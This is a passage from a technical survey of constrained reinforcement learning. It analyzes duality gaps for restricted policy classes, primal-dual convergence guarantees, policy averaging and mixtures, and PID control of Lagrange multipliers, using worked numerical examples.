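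Theorem 2 compares D_θ with R*, the best reward over all policies. The duality gap of the restricted problem is instead D_θ − R_θ, where R_θ is the best reward among policies in the class that meet the limit. In the two-option problem with deterministic policies only, D_θ and R* are both 1/2, so they don't differ, but R_θ is 0, so the duality gap is 1/2.

Enlarging the class reduces this gap. If the policies that choose option A with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 are also available, the dual bound stays at 1/2 and the best feasible policy earns 1/3, which leaves a gap of 1/6. A restriction can also lower the reward without creating a gap. If the class contains all policies that choose A with probability at most 0.4, and no others, R_θ and D_θ are both 0.4.

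It takes only one good policy in the class to keep the gap small. Suppose some policy in the class meets the limit and earns at least R* − e. Then R_θ is at least R* − e. The dual bound D_θ is at least R_θ, and it is at most R* because the class is smaller than the set of all policies. Together,

R* − e ≤ R_θ ≤ D_θ ≤ R*

so the duality gap is at most e.

An ε-universal class always contains such a policy, provided that some policy can meet the tightened limit. The network can copy the best policy for a limit tightened by ε/(1 − γ)². The copy's cost exceeds the original's by at most the tightening, so the copy still meets the limit b. Its reward falls short of R* by at most (1 + λ_ε)ε/(1 − γ)². The corrected bound therefore also applies to the restricted problem's own duality gap. The argument also shows that ε-universality is a much stronger assumption than necessary, because the network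 has to copy only one policy, and only the copy's total reward and cost need to be close to the original's.

### Whether a neural network qualifies

Paternain and colleagues argue that neural networks can satisfy Definition 1 because they are universal function approximators, so enough parameters make ε as small as desired. At the end of the paper, they concede that most networks used in practice don't satisfy it, since they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Suppose a robot should pass an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. A single Gaussian can cover either one of the two directions or both along with the collision course between them. If the two directions are narrow and far apart, the distance in Definition 1 is at least about 1. A network that outputs a mixture of several Gaussians would solve this particular problem.

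Other obstacles remain for any such output. Taken literally, the definition covers policies that choose one exact steering angle in each state. A policy with a probability density chooses that exact angle with probability zero, so it is at the maximum distance of 2 from such a policy. Excluding the policies that choose one exact angle helps little, because the remaining policies can still change abruptly between nearby states, while networks are normally continuous in their input.

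Suppose π chooses actions from a set A₁ in every state to the left of some line and from a disjoint set A₂ in every state to the right. Let q(s) be the probability that the network's policy assigns to A₁ in state s. The distance between the two policies is at least 2(1 − q(s)) on the left and at least 2q(s) on the right. If the network is continuous, q(s) is nearly the same on both sides close to the line, so the two distances there add up to nearly 2 or more, and one of them must be nearly 1 or more. Therefore, no continuous network can be ε-universal for any ε below 1, however many parameters it has. This does not contradict the universal approximation theorems, since their uniform guarantees are for continuous functions.

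Good policies often have jumps, because the action that maximizes reward minus weighted cost can switch abruptly between nearby states, for instance where passing an obstacle on the right becomes shorter than passing it on the left. A continuous steering policy that switches between the two has to steer straight ahead, toward the obstacle, somewhere in between.

Whether this hurts the total reward and cost depends on how often the robot is there. One of the NeurIPS referees objected, after reading the rebuttal, that the bound is still a worst case over states. The proof of Lemma 1 doesn't need the worst case. It uses the maximum over states only to bound an average over the states that π visits, so this average can replace ε. Suppose the network copies π exactly except in a thin band around the line, and π spends a share w of its discounted time in the band. The average error is then at most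 2w. A steeper network has a thinner band, and w shrinks towards zero unless π spends a positive share of its discounted time exactly on the line.

So a continuous network can come as close as desired to the value of a policy that jumps, even though it never satisfies Definition 1. However, for γ = 0.99 and a multiplier of 5, the corrected bound with 2w in place of ε is 120,000w. It guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the robot spends at most 1/120,000 of its discounted time in the band. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller if the robot can easily recover from mistakes in the band.

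Deterministic policies are another class that can have no duality gap despite being far from universal. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove that the gap is zero over all deterministic policies in continuous problems where no single state has positive probability, such as a linear control system with Gaussian noise. The 2019 proof does not cover deterministic policies, so they instead show that the set of reward and constraint values these policies can achieve is convex.

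The two-option problem illustrates this result. Let the policy also observe a random number x, uniform between 0 and 1, that has no effect on reward or cost. A rule that picks A when x is below a threshold t, and B otherwise, is deterministic and has a single parameter. Its expected reward and cost both equal t, so t = 1/2 is optimal and the gap disappears. Yet every threshold rule is at distance 2, for some values of x, from the policy that picks B when x is below 1/2 and A when it is above. The theorem of Rozada and colleagues covers all deterministic policies, however irregular, but a network of fixed size again represents only some of them.

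### Assumption 1 and Theorem 3

A policy class with a small duality gap is only useful if training can find the right multiplier. Dual descent has to maximize the Lagrangian at each λ, which is a nonconvex problem for a neural network. Paternain and colleagues therefore assume (Assumption 1) that for every λ ≥ 0, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within a fixed δ of the highest value in the class.

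The referee who objected to the loss from parameterization also found this assumption unrealistic, because firm performance guarantees are difficult to obtain in deep learning. The reply, which NeurIPS also published, presented the theorem as a reduction, meaning that anyone who can solve unconstrained reinforcement learning problems well can also solve constrained ones. But the assumption must hold with the same δ for all multipliers, which is more demanding than solving one problem well, since the Lagrangian grows with λ. At λ = 1,000, a policy that earns the best possible reward but whose cost is 0.01 above the minimum may fall up to 10 short of the Lagrangian's maximum. In practice, the assumption only needs to hold for the multipliers that training reaches.

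Under this assumption, the measured violation is a usable direction for updating λ. If λ_θ minimizes d_θ, and the learner returns a policy π† at λ, then

d_θ(λ) − D_θ ≤ (λ − λ_θ)(b − C(π†)) + δ

Each update with step size η therefore moves λ closer to λ_θ as long as the dual value is still clearly too high. Let G be the largest possible value of (C(π) − b)², and let ζ be the desired accuracy. While d_θ(λ) exceeds D_θ by more than ηG/2 + δ + ζ, the squared distance to λ_θ falls by at least 2ηζ at every update. Since a squared distance cannot become negative, this can happen at most

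K ≤ (λ₀ − λ_θ)² / (2ηζ)

times, where λ₀ is the initial multiplier. Theorem 3 concludes that after this many updates at most,

R* − (1 + λ_ε) ε/(1 − γ) ≤ d_θ(λ_K) ≤ R* + ηG/2 + δ + ζ

The left side comes from Theorem 2 and needs the same correction. It also holds for every multiplier, trained or not, so it gives no information about training. The right side does not depend on ε-universality.

The upper bound on the number of updates can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a limit of b = 50, a starting multiplier of 0 and an optimal one of 5, G is 2,500. Keeping both ηG/2 and ζ at 1 requires η = 0.0008, and K can be as high as 15,625. Each update requires a reinforcement learning run that ends within δ of the best policy in the class. The proof covers only the first time the dual value comes this close to its minimum, and does not show that later multipliers keep it there.

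More importantly, the theorem bounds the dual value d_θ(λ_K), not the cost of any policy. Paternain and colleagues say, when setting out the constrained problem, that their algorithm yields "a locally optimal, feasible solution", but no theorem in the paper establishes feasibility. The two-option problem shows the difference even when all policies are available and the learner makes no errors. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the learner picks A in each of the first 20 updates. A has a cost of 1 against a limit of 1/2, so each update raises λ by 0.05. After 20 updates λ is 1 and the dual value is exactly 1/2, as Theorem 3 guarantees. But all 20 policies had a cost of twice the limit, and at λ = 1 the learner may return any policy.

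### Two experiments

Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid, where an agent must cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step elsewhere. The bridge on the shorter route is unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99 percent probability. The policy is a table of probabilities for the four directions of movement, not a neural network. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner maximization exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge.

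They then made the policy coarser by grouping neighboring cells, so the agent had to use the same probabilities in every cell of a group. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. Paternain and colleagues attribute this to the larger ε of the coarser tables, but under Definition 1, ε differs little between these tables. If a group has two cells, a policy that goes up in one and right in the other is at distance 1 from the closest shared rule. With four directions, the worst distance is 1.5 for any group of four or more cells. Coarser grouping does affect whether the table can still describe a route over the safe bridge, which fits the earlier argument that one good policy is enough.

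The experiment in the safe-policies paper supports the same conclusion. Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with 99.9 percent probability. Its policy was a Gaussian with a fixed variance of 0.5 in each direction, and training adjusted only the mean. Such a policy cannot closely approximate one that always moves in nearly the same direction, so the class is far from universal. Still, the average safety reached the required level for all five obstacles after about 10,000 iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. The algorithm evidently found a policy in this class that met the limits.

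This experiment also shows that the multiplier in Theorem 2 reflects how much a constraint limits the reward. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for an obstacle that was easy to go around, to 2.835, for one near the goal that forced a long detour. When Paternain and colleagues removed one obstacle at a time and retrained, removing the one with the largest multiplier improved the reward most, and removing the one with the smallest improved it least. When a multiplier is larger, the bound allows a larger loss for the same representation error.

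### Later bounds on the parameterization gap

Later reinforcement learning papers reuse the 2019 result with few changes. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) assumes an ε-universal policy class and derives a loss proportional to ε/(1 − γ), with ε as small as the parameterization allows. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) uses a version of Theorem 2 to argue that its deep learning scheduler has an approximately zero duality gap. A continuous network cannot meet the definition of ε-universality for a small ε, as the argument about jumps shows. Instead of this definition, theorems about the final policy use a term, ε_bias, that measures how well the policy class can represent the ideal policy updates.

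More precise bounds exist for supervised learning, where a model predicts labels under constraints such as fairness. These problems are easier because a prediction does not affect which example comes next, so errors do not build up and the bounds have no factor of 1/(1 − γ). In *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020), the loss again depends on the multipliers. If the constraints are easy to satisfy, the only loss is the error in approximating the optimal solution, but hard constraints require a very rich model. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) adds an error term that depends on the number of training samples. A supervised version of the gap also arises for language models trained under constraints.

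In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) ask whether the model for the optimal multiplier satisfies the constraints, which Theorem 3 leaves open. They start from a bound of Mν(1 + λ̃) on the duality gap, where ν is the model's approximation error, M limits how fast the losses can change, and λ̃ is the total size of the multipliers in a slightly modified dual problem. The error ν is a mean-square error over inputs, so a sharp jump in a small region adds little to it. But Elenter and colleagues stress that this bound concerns only the value. In their fairness experiment, at least one constraint was violated in 85 percent of the iterations after accuracy had settled.

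They then prove a bound on the constraints themselves. Let ℓ(f) be the list of constraint values of any model f that minimizes the Lagrangian at the model class's optimal multipliers, and ℓ(φ*) the same list for the best solution without the restriction to the class. Then

‖ℓ(f) − ℓ(φ*)‖² ≤ 2βMν(1 + ‖λ‖₁)(1 + √(β/μ))²

where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. The numbers μ and β are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the unrestricted dual function between its own optimal multipliers and those of the model class. Because the left side is a square, a model class with a hundredth of the approximation error reduces the bound on the constraint error only to a tenth. Still, a rich enough class makes the model at the optimal multiplier nearly feasible, without averaging over training.

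This result requires a strongly convex objective, which ensures that the unrestricted problem has only one solution at each multiplier. Common losses such as the squared error can provide this, but constrained reinforcement learning does not, because its Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure. In the two-option problem, the dual function is two straight lines that meet in a corner at λ = 1. The lines have no curvature, so μ would be zero, and no finite β holds at the corner. Even a network that represents every policy exactly would therefore not satisfy the theorem's conditions unless a regularization term added curvature.

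## Convergence proofs for slow multipliers and for averaged policies, 2005 to 2021

Primal-dual training updates the multiplier before the policy has adapted to its current value, and convergence proofs handle this lag in two ways. The older proofs, from 2005 onwards, require the multiplier to change slowly enough for the policy to adapt. The finite-time proofs that appeared around 2020 allow the policy to lag and instead bound averages over training.

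### Slow multipliers

In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of future reward that guides changes to the policy. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, analyzed such an algorithm for constrained problems using stochastic approximation on several timescales and the envelope theorem from economics. If a policy π already maximizes L(π, λ), adjusting it slightly gains nothing to first order, so a small change in λ affects the maximum only through λ's direct effect on L. The dual function is this maximum as a function of λ, and wherever it is differentiable, its slope is −(C(π) − b). The measured violation is therefore the right signal for updating λ, provided that the policy has fully adapted.

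Separate timescales are meant to ensure this. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the conditions for neural policies. Let αₖ be the step size of the policy and ηₖ that of the multiplier at update k. They require

Σ αₖ = Σ ηₖ = ∞,  Σ (αₖ² + ηₖ²) < ∞,  and  ηₖ/αₖ → 0

An example is αₖ = 1/k^0.6 and ηₖ = 1/k. The infinite sums allow both variables to move any distance, and the finite sums of squares make the sampling noise average out. Because the ratio ηₖ/αₖ goes to zero, λ eventually changes so little over many policy updates that the proof can treat it as constant. The policy then follows the gradient of the Lagrangian to a stationary point, and λ responds to the constraint violation there.

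This argument is asymptotic and does not bound the number of updates needed to reach a good policy, which can be very large. For example, if ηₖ = 1/k and the policy exceeds its constraint limit by 1/2 at every update, a multiplier that starts at 0 needs 12,367 updates to reach 5 and about 272 million to reach 10, because the sum of 1/k grows only logarithmically.

Theorem 1 of Tessler and colleagues establishes convergence, with probability 1, to a fixed point that is only locally optimal. They show that this point meets the cost limit if every local minimum of the cost does so and λ has no upper bound. Without the assumption about local minima, training could stop at a policy that exceeds the cost limit even though no small change to its parameters would lower the cost. They concede that the constraint then only regularizes the policy, with a strength set by the largest multiplier allowed.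 Ding and colleagues also classify as local the 2012 guarantee of Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan for an actor-critic method with function approximation. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) likewise proves convergence to locally optimal policies, for constraints on the high-cost tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean.

Later work added rates for this kind of result. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, bound the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε. The bound grows roughly as 1/ε^2.5. But a small gradient is weak evidence of a good policy. In the two-option problem, the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − λ), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is the probability of picking A. This is close to zero whenever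 the policy almost always picks the same option, even if the other option is better at the current multiplier.

In the two-option problem, a slow multiplier can also converge while the policy does not. Suppose the policy is the best response at each update and ηₖ = 1/k. The multiplier rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above 1, by ever smaller amounts, so it converges to 1, but the policy keeps switching between A and B. The general two-timescale theorem excludes this case because it requires the policy's resting point to vary continuously with λ, but here it jumps from p = 1 to p = 0.

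Tessler and colleagues did not follow their own conditions closely in their experiments. Their algorithm has three timescales, with the critic fastest, the policy slower and the multiplier slowest. In the robot simulations, however, the critic had a lower learning rate than the policy (0.00015 against 0.0003). The multiplier's rate started at 0.0000005, and they repeatedly scaled it by 1 − 10⁻⁹ to avoid oscillations. A rate that shrinks geometrically has a finite sum, contrary to the first condition. This hardly matters in a run of one million samples, since even a reduction at every sample would lower the rate by only 0.1 percent.

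Six simulated robots had to walk, hop or swim while using at most 25 percent of the available motor torque on average. After training, three exceeded the limit by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and one used only 15.2 percent. The adaptive multiplier did much better than a fixed one in some cases. The half-cheetah robot earned a reward of 1,547 with it, and roughly zero with either of the two fixed weights that met the limit. For the two-legged walker, training without a penalty happened to meet the limit and earned 3,364, while the adaptive method earned 592 and slightly exceeded the limit. These results suggest that a slow multiplier is a useful heuristic, but the convergence theorem explains little of its success.

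### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding and colleagues introduced the natural policy gradient primal-dual method in 2020 and strengthened its analysis in their 2022 paper. Its guarantee is global and holds after a finite number of steps. For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, one iteration consists of two updates:

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp( η₁ A_t(s, a) / (1 − γ) )

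λ_{t+1} = the value closest to λ_t + η₂(C(π_t) − b) in the interval [0, 2/((1 − γ)ξ)]

Here A_t(s, a) is the advantage of action a, which is how much more total penalized reward r − λ_t c it brings in state s than the current policy's actions do on average. The first update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that increases with its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Slater's condition with slack ξ implies that the optimal multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), so the interval in the second update, which extends to twice this bound, contains it.

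An ordinary policy gradient makes small changes in states that the policy seldom visits. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary one by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For tabular policies, this cancels the effect of visit frequency on the update. Ding and colleagues also analyzed the ordinary gradient, whose error bound shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), grows with the number of states and actions, and requires a starting policy whose reward is at least R*.

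For the natural gradient, Theorem 9 fixes η₁ = 2 log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T. After T steps,

R* − (1/T) Σ R(π_t) ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

max(0, (1/T) Σ (C(π_t) − b)) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

These bounds do not depend on the number of states or actions, but the discount factor makes them very loose. With γ = 0.99, it takes 4.9 billion steps before the first inequality guarantees an average shortfall of at most 1 out of a possible total of 100.

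Both inequalities concern averages because neither reward nor cost improves steadily. Ding and colleagues prove that no policy update decreases R(π) − λ_t C(π), but an update can meet this condition by raising both reward and cost. After λ changes, the next update may partly undo the last one.

The two-option problem shows the lag. The policy update multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(η₁(1 − λ)). With T = 1,000, η₁ is about 1.39 and η₂ about 0.063. If the run starts at p = 1/2 and λ = 0, the first update multiplies the odds by 4. The odds keep growing until λ passes 1 at step 34, when they exceed ten billion to one. They then start to fall, but the policy still picks A almost always, so λ keeps rising. B does not become the more likely option until about step 67, when λ is close to 2. That is far too high, and the same overshoot follows in the other direction.

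### Summing the multiplier updates

A guarantee for averages can survive these swings because the multiplier records the total violation. Consider the basic update λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(C(π_k) − b)). Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the result, so

λ_{k+1} − λ_k ≥ η(C(π_k) − b)

Adding this up over K updates cancels every multiplier except the first and the last. Dividing by ηK gives

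(1/K) Σ (C(π_k) − b) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

where λ₀ is the initial multiplier and λ_K the final one. The average violation is at most the net rise of the multiplier divided by ηK. This holds for any sequence of policies, good or bad. The quality of the policies matters because it keeps λ_K bounded. If no update ever reduced the cost, λ_K would grow in proportion to K and the bound would never shrink.

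A similar calculation with the squares of the multipliers covers the reward. If each policy is a best response to its multiplier, its Lagrangian is at least R*, hence R(π_k) ≥ R* + λ_k(C(π_k) − b). Squaring the multiplier update and adding up shows that

(1/K) Σ λ_k(C(π_k) − b) ≥ −λ₀²/(2ηK) − ηG/2

where G is again the largest possible squared violation. With λ₀ = 0, the average reward is therefore at most ηG/2 below R*. A large η gives a better bound on the violation and a worse one on the reward. Setting η in proportion to 1/√K makes both errors shrink as 1/√K, the rate in Theorem 9.

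Ding and colleagues cannot use the simple sum to bound the violation, because their multiplier also has an upper limit, and further violations no longer increase λ once it reaches that limit. They instead bound the reward shortfall plus a penalty M on each unit of average violation, with M at least 2λ*. Suppose this total is at most δ for a policy that exceeds the cost limit by v > 0. The perturbation function of the 2019 proof implies that exceeding the limit by v can raise the reward above R* by at most λ*v. Hence (M − λ*)v ≤ δ, and because M ≥ 2λ*, v is at most 2δ/M. This step needs a single policy whose reward and cost equal the training averages, and one exists because the set of occupancy measures is convex.

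Now let the two-option problem run for K = 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, a multiplier that starts at 0, a best response at each step and ties going to B. Each choice of A again raises λ by 0.05, and each choice of B lowers it by 0.05. Training proceeds as follows:

| Steps | Policy | Multiplier after each step | Times A | Times B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | always A | rises from 0.05 to 1 | 20 | 0 |
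| 21 to 1,000 | B and A in turn | 0.95 and 1 in turn | 490 | 490 |

Training selects A at 510 of the 1,000 steps, so the average cost is 0.51. The multiplier rises by a net 1, which bounds the average violation by 1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.01, exactly the excess over the limit. The average reward is also 0.51, slightly above the best feasible value. These averages look excellent, but A costs 1 and B costs 0, so no individual policy has a cost near the average. The policy at step 1,000 is A, and one more step of training would have ended with B.

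A different step size changes the average cost, but the policy still alternates once the multiplier reaches 1. With η = 0.01, the multiplier takes 200 steps to reach 1 and the average cost is 0.6. With η = 1, it takes two steps and the average cost is 0.501.

### The error term for restricted policies

Theorem 9 covers the tabular case. For large problems, Ding and colleagues consider log-linear policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)) for a fixed list of features φ. The ideal update would add to each action's score, θ·φ(s, a), its action values, which are the expected totals of reward and cost after that action. In a log-linear policy, the scores can change only by a linear function of the features, so the algorithm fits such a function to the action values by least squares.

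Two errors remain. The estimation error ε_est comes from finite data and imperfect fitting, and more samples reduce it. The other error, ε_bias, is the mean squared error of the best fit in the states that the optimal policy visits, with actions drawn uniformly. The algorithm makes the fit on states that training visits, so features that work well there may still leave a large ε_bias. With exact fitting, the guarantee for log-linear policies is

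average reward shortfall ≤ c / ((1 − γ)⁵ √T) + (2 + 4/ξ) √(|A| ε_bias) / (1 − γ)²

where c does not depend on T. The average violation has a bound of the same form with smaller powers of 1/(1 − γ). Ding and colleagues also extend the analysis to general smooth policies, including neural networks, where the gradient of the log-probability takes the place of the features.

A small ε_bias does not require the policy class to approximate every policy, as ε-universality does. But the last term does not shrink as T grows, and its factor is large. With γ = 0.99, four actions and a slack of ξ = 10, the term is below 1 only if the root-mean-square error of the fitted action values is below about 0.00002, while the values themselves can be as high as 100.

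When the algorithm must also estimate everything from simulated episodes, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes to reach an error of ε, apart from ε_bias. Their 2020 analysis gave 1/ε⁶, so halving the error now takes 16 times as many episodes instead of 64. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) studies a version that learns from one continuous trajectory, which is closer to how a physical system would collect data.

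### Four things one could average

The theorems bound averages of reward and cost over training, but these averages are not a policy that a robot can run. An engineer who wants to deploy "the average policy" could average any of several other things, and most of these choices are not equivalent.

Averaging occupancy measures preserves the guarantee. A mixture policy does this without any calculation, and the recovery formula turns the same average into a single stationary policy. The formula is practical for small tables, but it requires the visit frequencies of every stored policy, which are unknown for policies that act on camera images. A new network could approximate the stationary policy by learning to imitate the mixture's actions, but the theorems do not cover the imitation error. The network may also be unable to represent the stationary policy, even if it can represent every stored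 policy.

Averaging action probabilities means using (1/T) Σ π_t(a | s) in each state. Lu and colleagues write the mixture policy in this notation, although they describe it as drawing a stored policy at random. The two are equivalent in a one-step problem, but with several states, averaging the probabilities can be dangerous. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a left or a right corridor. One policy always goes left and drives safely there, but would crash in the right corridor, which it never enters. Another always goes right and would crash in the left corridor. Each has a cost of zero, and so does their mixture. With averaged action probabilities, the robot enters either corridor half of the time and, once inside, takes the wrong policy's action with probability 1/2, so it crashes in half of its episodes. The recovery formula avoids this because it gives a policy no weight in states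 it never visits.

None of these theorems covers averaging network weights, which can fail even with one parameter. If θ is the log-odds of A, then θ = 4 gives p = 0.98 and θ = −2 gives p = 0.12, for an average of 0.55. The average parameter, θ = 1, gives p = 0.73 and a much higher cost. In larger networks, two sets of weights can represent the same policy with their hidden units in a different order, and their average may represent a different policy. Weight averaging may still work well when the networks are similar, but the resulting policy would have to be tested to show that it is safe.

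### Mixtures as deployed policies

A mixture policy is a valid solution to the constrained problem because the problem limits only the expected cost. For example, a company that runs thousands of episodes and cares about total energy use can draw a stored policy for each episode and get the result the theorem guarantees. This guarantee doesn't require training to converge, so it holds even when oscillations would make the final policy unusable.

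One drawback of the mixture is the storage it needs. A network with one million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so 10,000 stored policies take up 40 gigabytes. In principle, far fewer are enough. With one cost limit, some mixture of at most two stored policies has no higher cost and no lower reward than the full mixture, by the same counting of constraints that limits randomization in the linear program. In the example, one copy of A and one of B would be enough. But finding the right pair requires accurate estimates of every candidate's reward and cost.

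Another way to save memory is to choose a random stopping step in advance and keep only the policy from that step. Before the draw, its expected reward and cost are the same as the mixture's, but the draw happens only once. In the 1,000-step example, the deployed policy would be A with probability 0.51, in which case it would exceed the limit in every future episode.

Even when a new policy is drawn for each episode, a mixture concentrates its cost in some of the episodes. Suppose an episode consists of 100 independent choices between A, which costs 1, and B, which costs 0, without discounting, and the limit is 50. An even mixture of "always A" and "always B" costs 100 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half. A stationary policy that picks A with probability 1/2 at each step has the same expected cost, but its episodes typically cost between 40 and 60. Lu and colleagues consider mixtures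 undesirable for safety-critical uses because a single drawn policy may violate the constraints badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make use of the alternation between policies by continuing to update the multiplier while the system runs.

### Strong violation and tightened limits

Ding and colleagues take the positive part only after adding up all violations, so cautious policies can offset unsafe ones. Strong violation takes it for each policy first:

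V_T = Σ max(0, C(π_t) − b)

In the 1,000-step run, the ordinary sum is 510 × 1/2 − 490 × 1/2 = 10, and the strong violation is 510 × 1/2 = 255.

At most V_T/δ of the policies can exceed the limit by more than δ, where V_T is the strong violation. If V_T grows more slowly than T, a randomly chosen policy is therefore increasingly likely to be nearly feasible as T grows. Algorithms from 2022 onwards use regularization to achieve this slower growth. The final policy could still exceed the limit by more than δ, and V_T does not measure reward.

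Tightening the limit during training removes the remaining average violation, although violations by some policies can still cancel against slack in others. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) trains against b − κ instead of b, with κ proportional to 1/√T and large enough to absorb the algorithm's error. The tighter limit also lowers the best achievable reward, measured per step, by at most κ divided by the slack in the constraint. Since κ and the algorithm's error shrink at the same rate, the number of samples needed for a reward within ε of the optimum still grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. An earlier method with zero violation needed 1/ε⁵. Ding and colleagues prove a similar corollary for their method, with zero violation on average over training.

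The algorithm of Bai and colleagues works on a table of estimated occupancy shares and needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. It averages the tables from all steps and applies the recovery formula once at the end. The averaged table satisfies the balance equations only approximately, so the recovered policy's actual occupancy shares differ from those in the table, and the proof must also account for this difference. The result is a single stationary policy, which avoids the storage and repeated draws that a mixture requires. The guarantee of zero violation holds in expectation over the randomness of training, so an individual run can still produce a policy that breaks the limit.

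They tested the method on a simulated queue with room for five customers, controlling both the arrival rate and the speed of service. In 200 runs of 100,000 steps, the tightened version satisfied both constraints by a clear margin, with about the same reward as the untightened version. The learning curves are averages over the runs.

Tightening the limit may not help the final policy of a primal-dual loop at all. If the limit in the two-option run is tightened to 0.49, A raises the multiplier by 0.051 and B lowers it by 0.049. Over 1,000 steps, the loop selects A exactly 500 times, and the average cost is 0.5, which meets the original limit. But half of the policies are still A, which costs twice what the original limit allows. The same happens with any tightened limit above zero, because B costs less than the limit and so lowers the multiplier until A is again the best response.

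## PID control of the Lagrange multiplier, from 2020

A stricter limit does not stop the multiplier from overshooting, because the update still responds too late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) changes the update rule instead. It uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering tool, to adjust the multiplier so that the cost moves toward its limit, much as a thermostat adjusts heating to reach a set temperature.

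### Why the multiplier overshoots

Engineers call the basic update integral control, because λ accumulates past violations. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and the cost falls steadily:

| Cost | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in λ | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The multiplier rises by 0.5 while the cost is falling toward the limit, and it peaks when the cost gets there. By then the penalty is larger than the policy needs, so the cost keeps falling and the policy gives up more reward than it has to. The multiplier comes down only gradually while the cost is below the limit, and this delay lets the cost climb back over it. In a regular oscillation, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with the basic update.

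### Friction in the training dynamics

They explain the oscillation with an equation of motion. Let θ be the policy's parameters, and let a dot stand for the rate of change over training time. If both variables follow their gradients continuously, then

θ̇ = ∇R − λ∇C  and  λ̇ = α(C − b)

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

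θ̈ + Aθ̇ + α(C − b)∇C = 0,  with  A = −∇²R + λ∇²C

This resembles the equation for a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the cost limit, and the matrix A, which contains second derivatives of reward and cost, acts as friction. The sum ½|θ̇|² + ½α(C − b)² corresponds to the energy of the spring and changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. Without friction, the energy never declines and the cost keeps oscillating.

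Platt and Barr analyzed these dynamics in 1987 for neural systems with equality constraints. According to Stooke and colleagues, they proved that the system converges to a point that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that friction acts in every direction. They also noted that the system tends to oscillate on the way, and they examined a remedy: adding a quadratic penalty (c/2)(C − b)² to the objective changes the friction matrix to

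A + c∇C∇Cᵀ + c(C − b)∇²C

The middle term always adds friction or leaves it unchanged, but the last one can reduce it.

The two-option problem has no friction at all, because reward and cost are both linear in p, the probability of choosing A. If p itself follows the gradient, then ṗ = 1 − λ and

p̈ + α(p − 1/2) = 0

When α = 1 and the starting point is p = 1/2 and λ = 0.8, p swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Raising α to 4 halves the size and period of the swings but does not stop them. These figures are for continuous time. When both variables are updated simultaneously in finite steps, the swings grow.

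Stooke and colleagues add friction through the multiplier instead of the objective. Their proportional term makes λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. In the equation for λ̇, it appears as the rate at which the cost is changing:

λ̇ = α(C − b) + βĊ

The friction matrix becomes A + β∇C∇Cᵀ, without the penalty method's troublesome last term. The system loses additional energy at the rate βĊ² whenever the cost changes. In the two-option problem with α = 1 and β = 2, p rises from the same start to about 0.57, then returns to 1/2 without dropping below it.

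A derivative term adds γC̈ to λ̇. In the two-option problem, this acts like extra mass, multiplying p̈ by 1 + γ. With γ = 3 and the same accumulated multiplier of 0.8, p swings only between 0.4 and 0.6, but it never settles. The derivative term can therefore reduce an overshoot without damping the oscillation that follows. Stooke and colleagues describe its effect as predictive but warn that it may cause instability.

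These arguments do not prove that a neural policy converges. Platt and Barr's condition requires the Lagrangian to be concave in the policy's parameters, and for a neural network it is not. The proportional term adds damping only in the direction in which cost changes fastest, while a network may have millions of parameters. The equations also assume exact gradients and continuous time. Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis, including how to choose the coefficients, to future work. The older convergence proofs do not cover this case either, because they require the multiplier to change slowly and PID control makes it change faster.

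### The update, term by term

After each batch of training, the algorithm measures the cost C and computes

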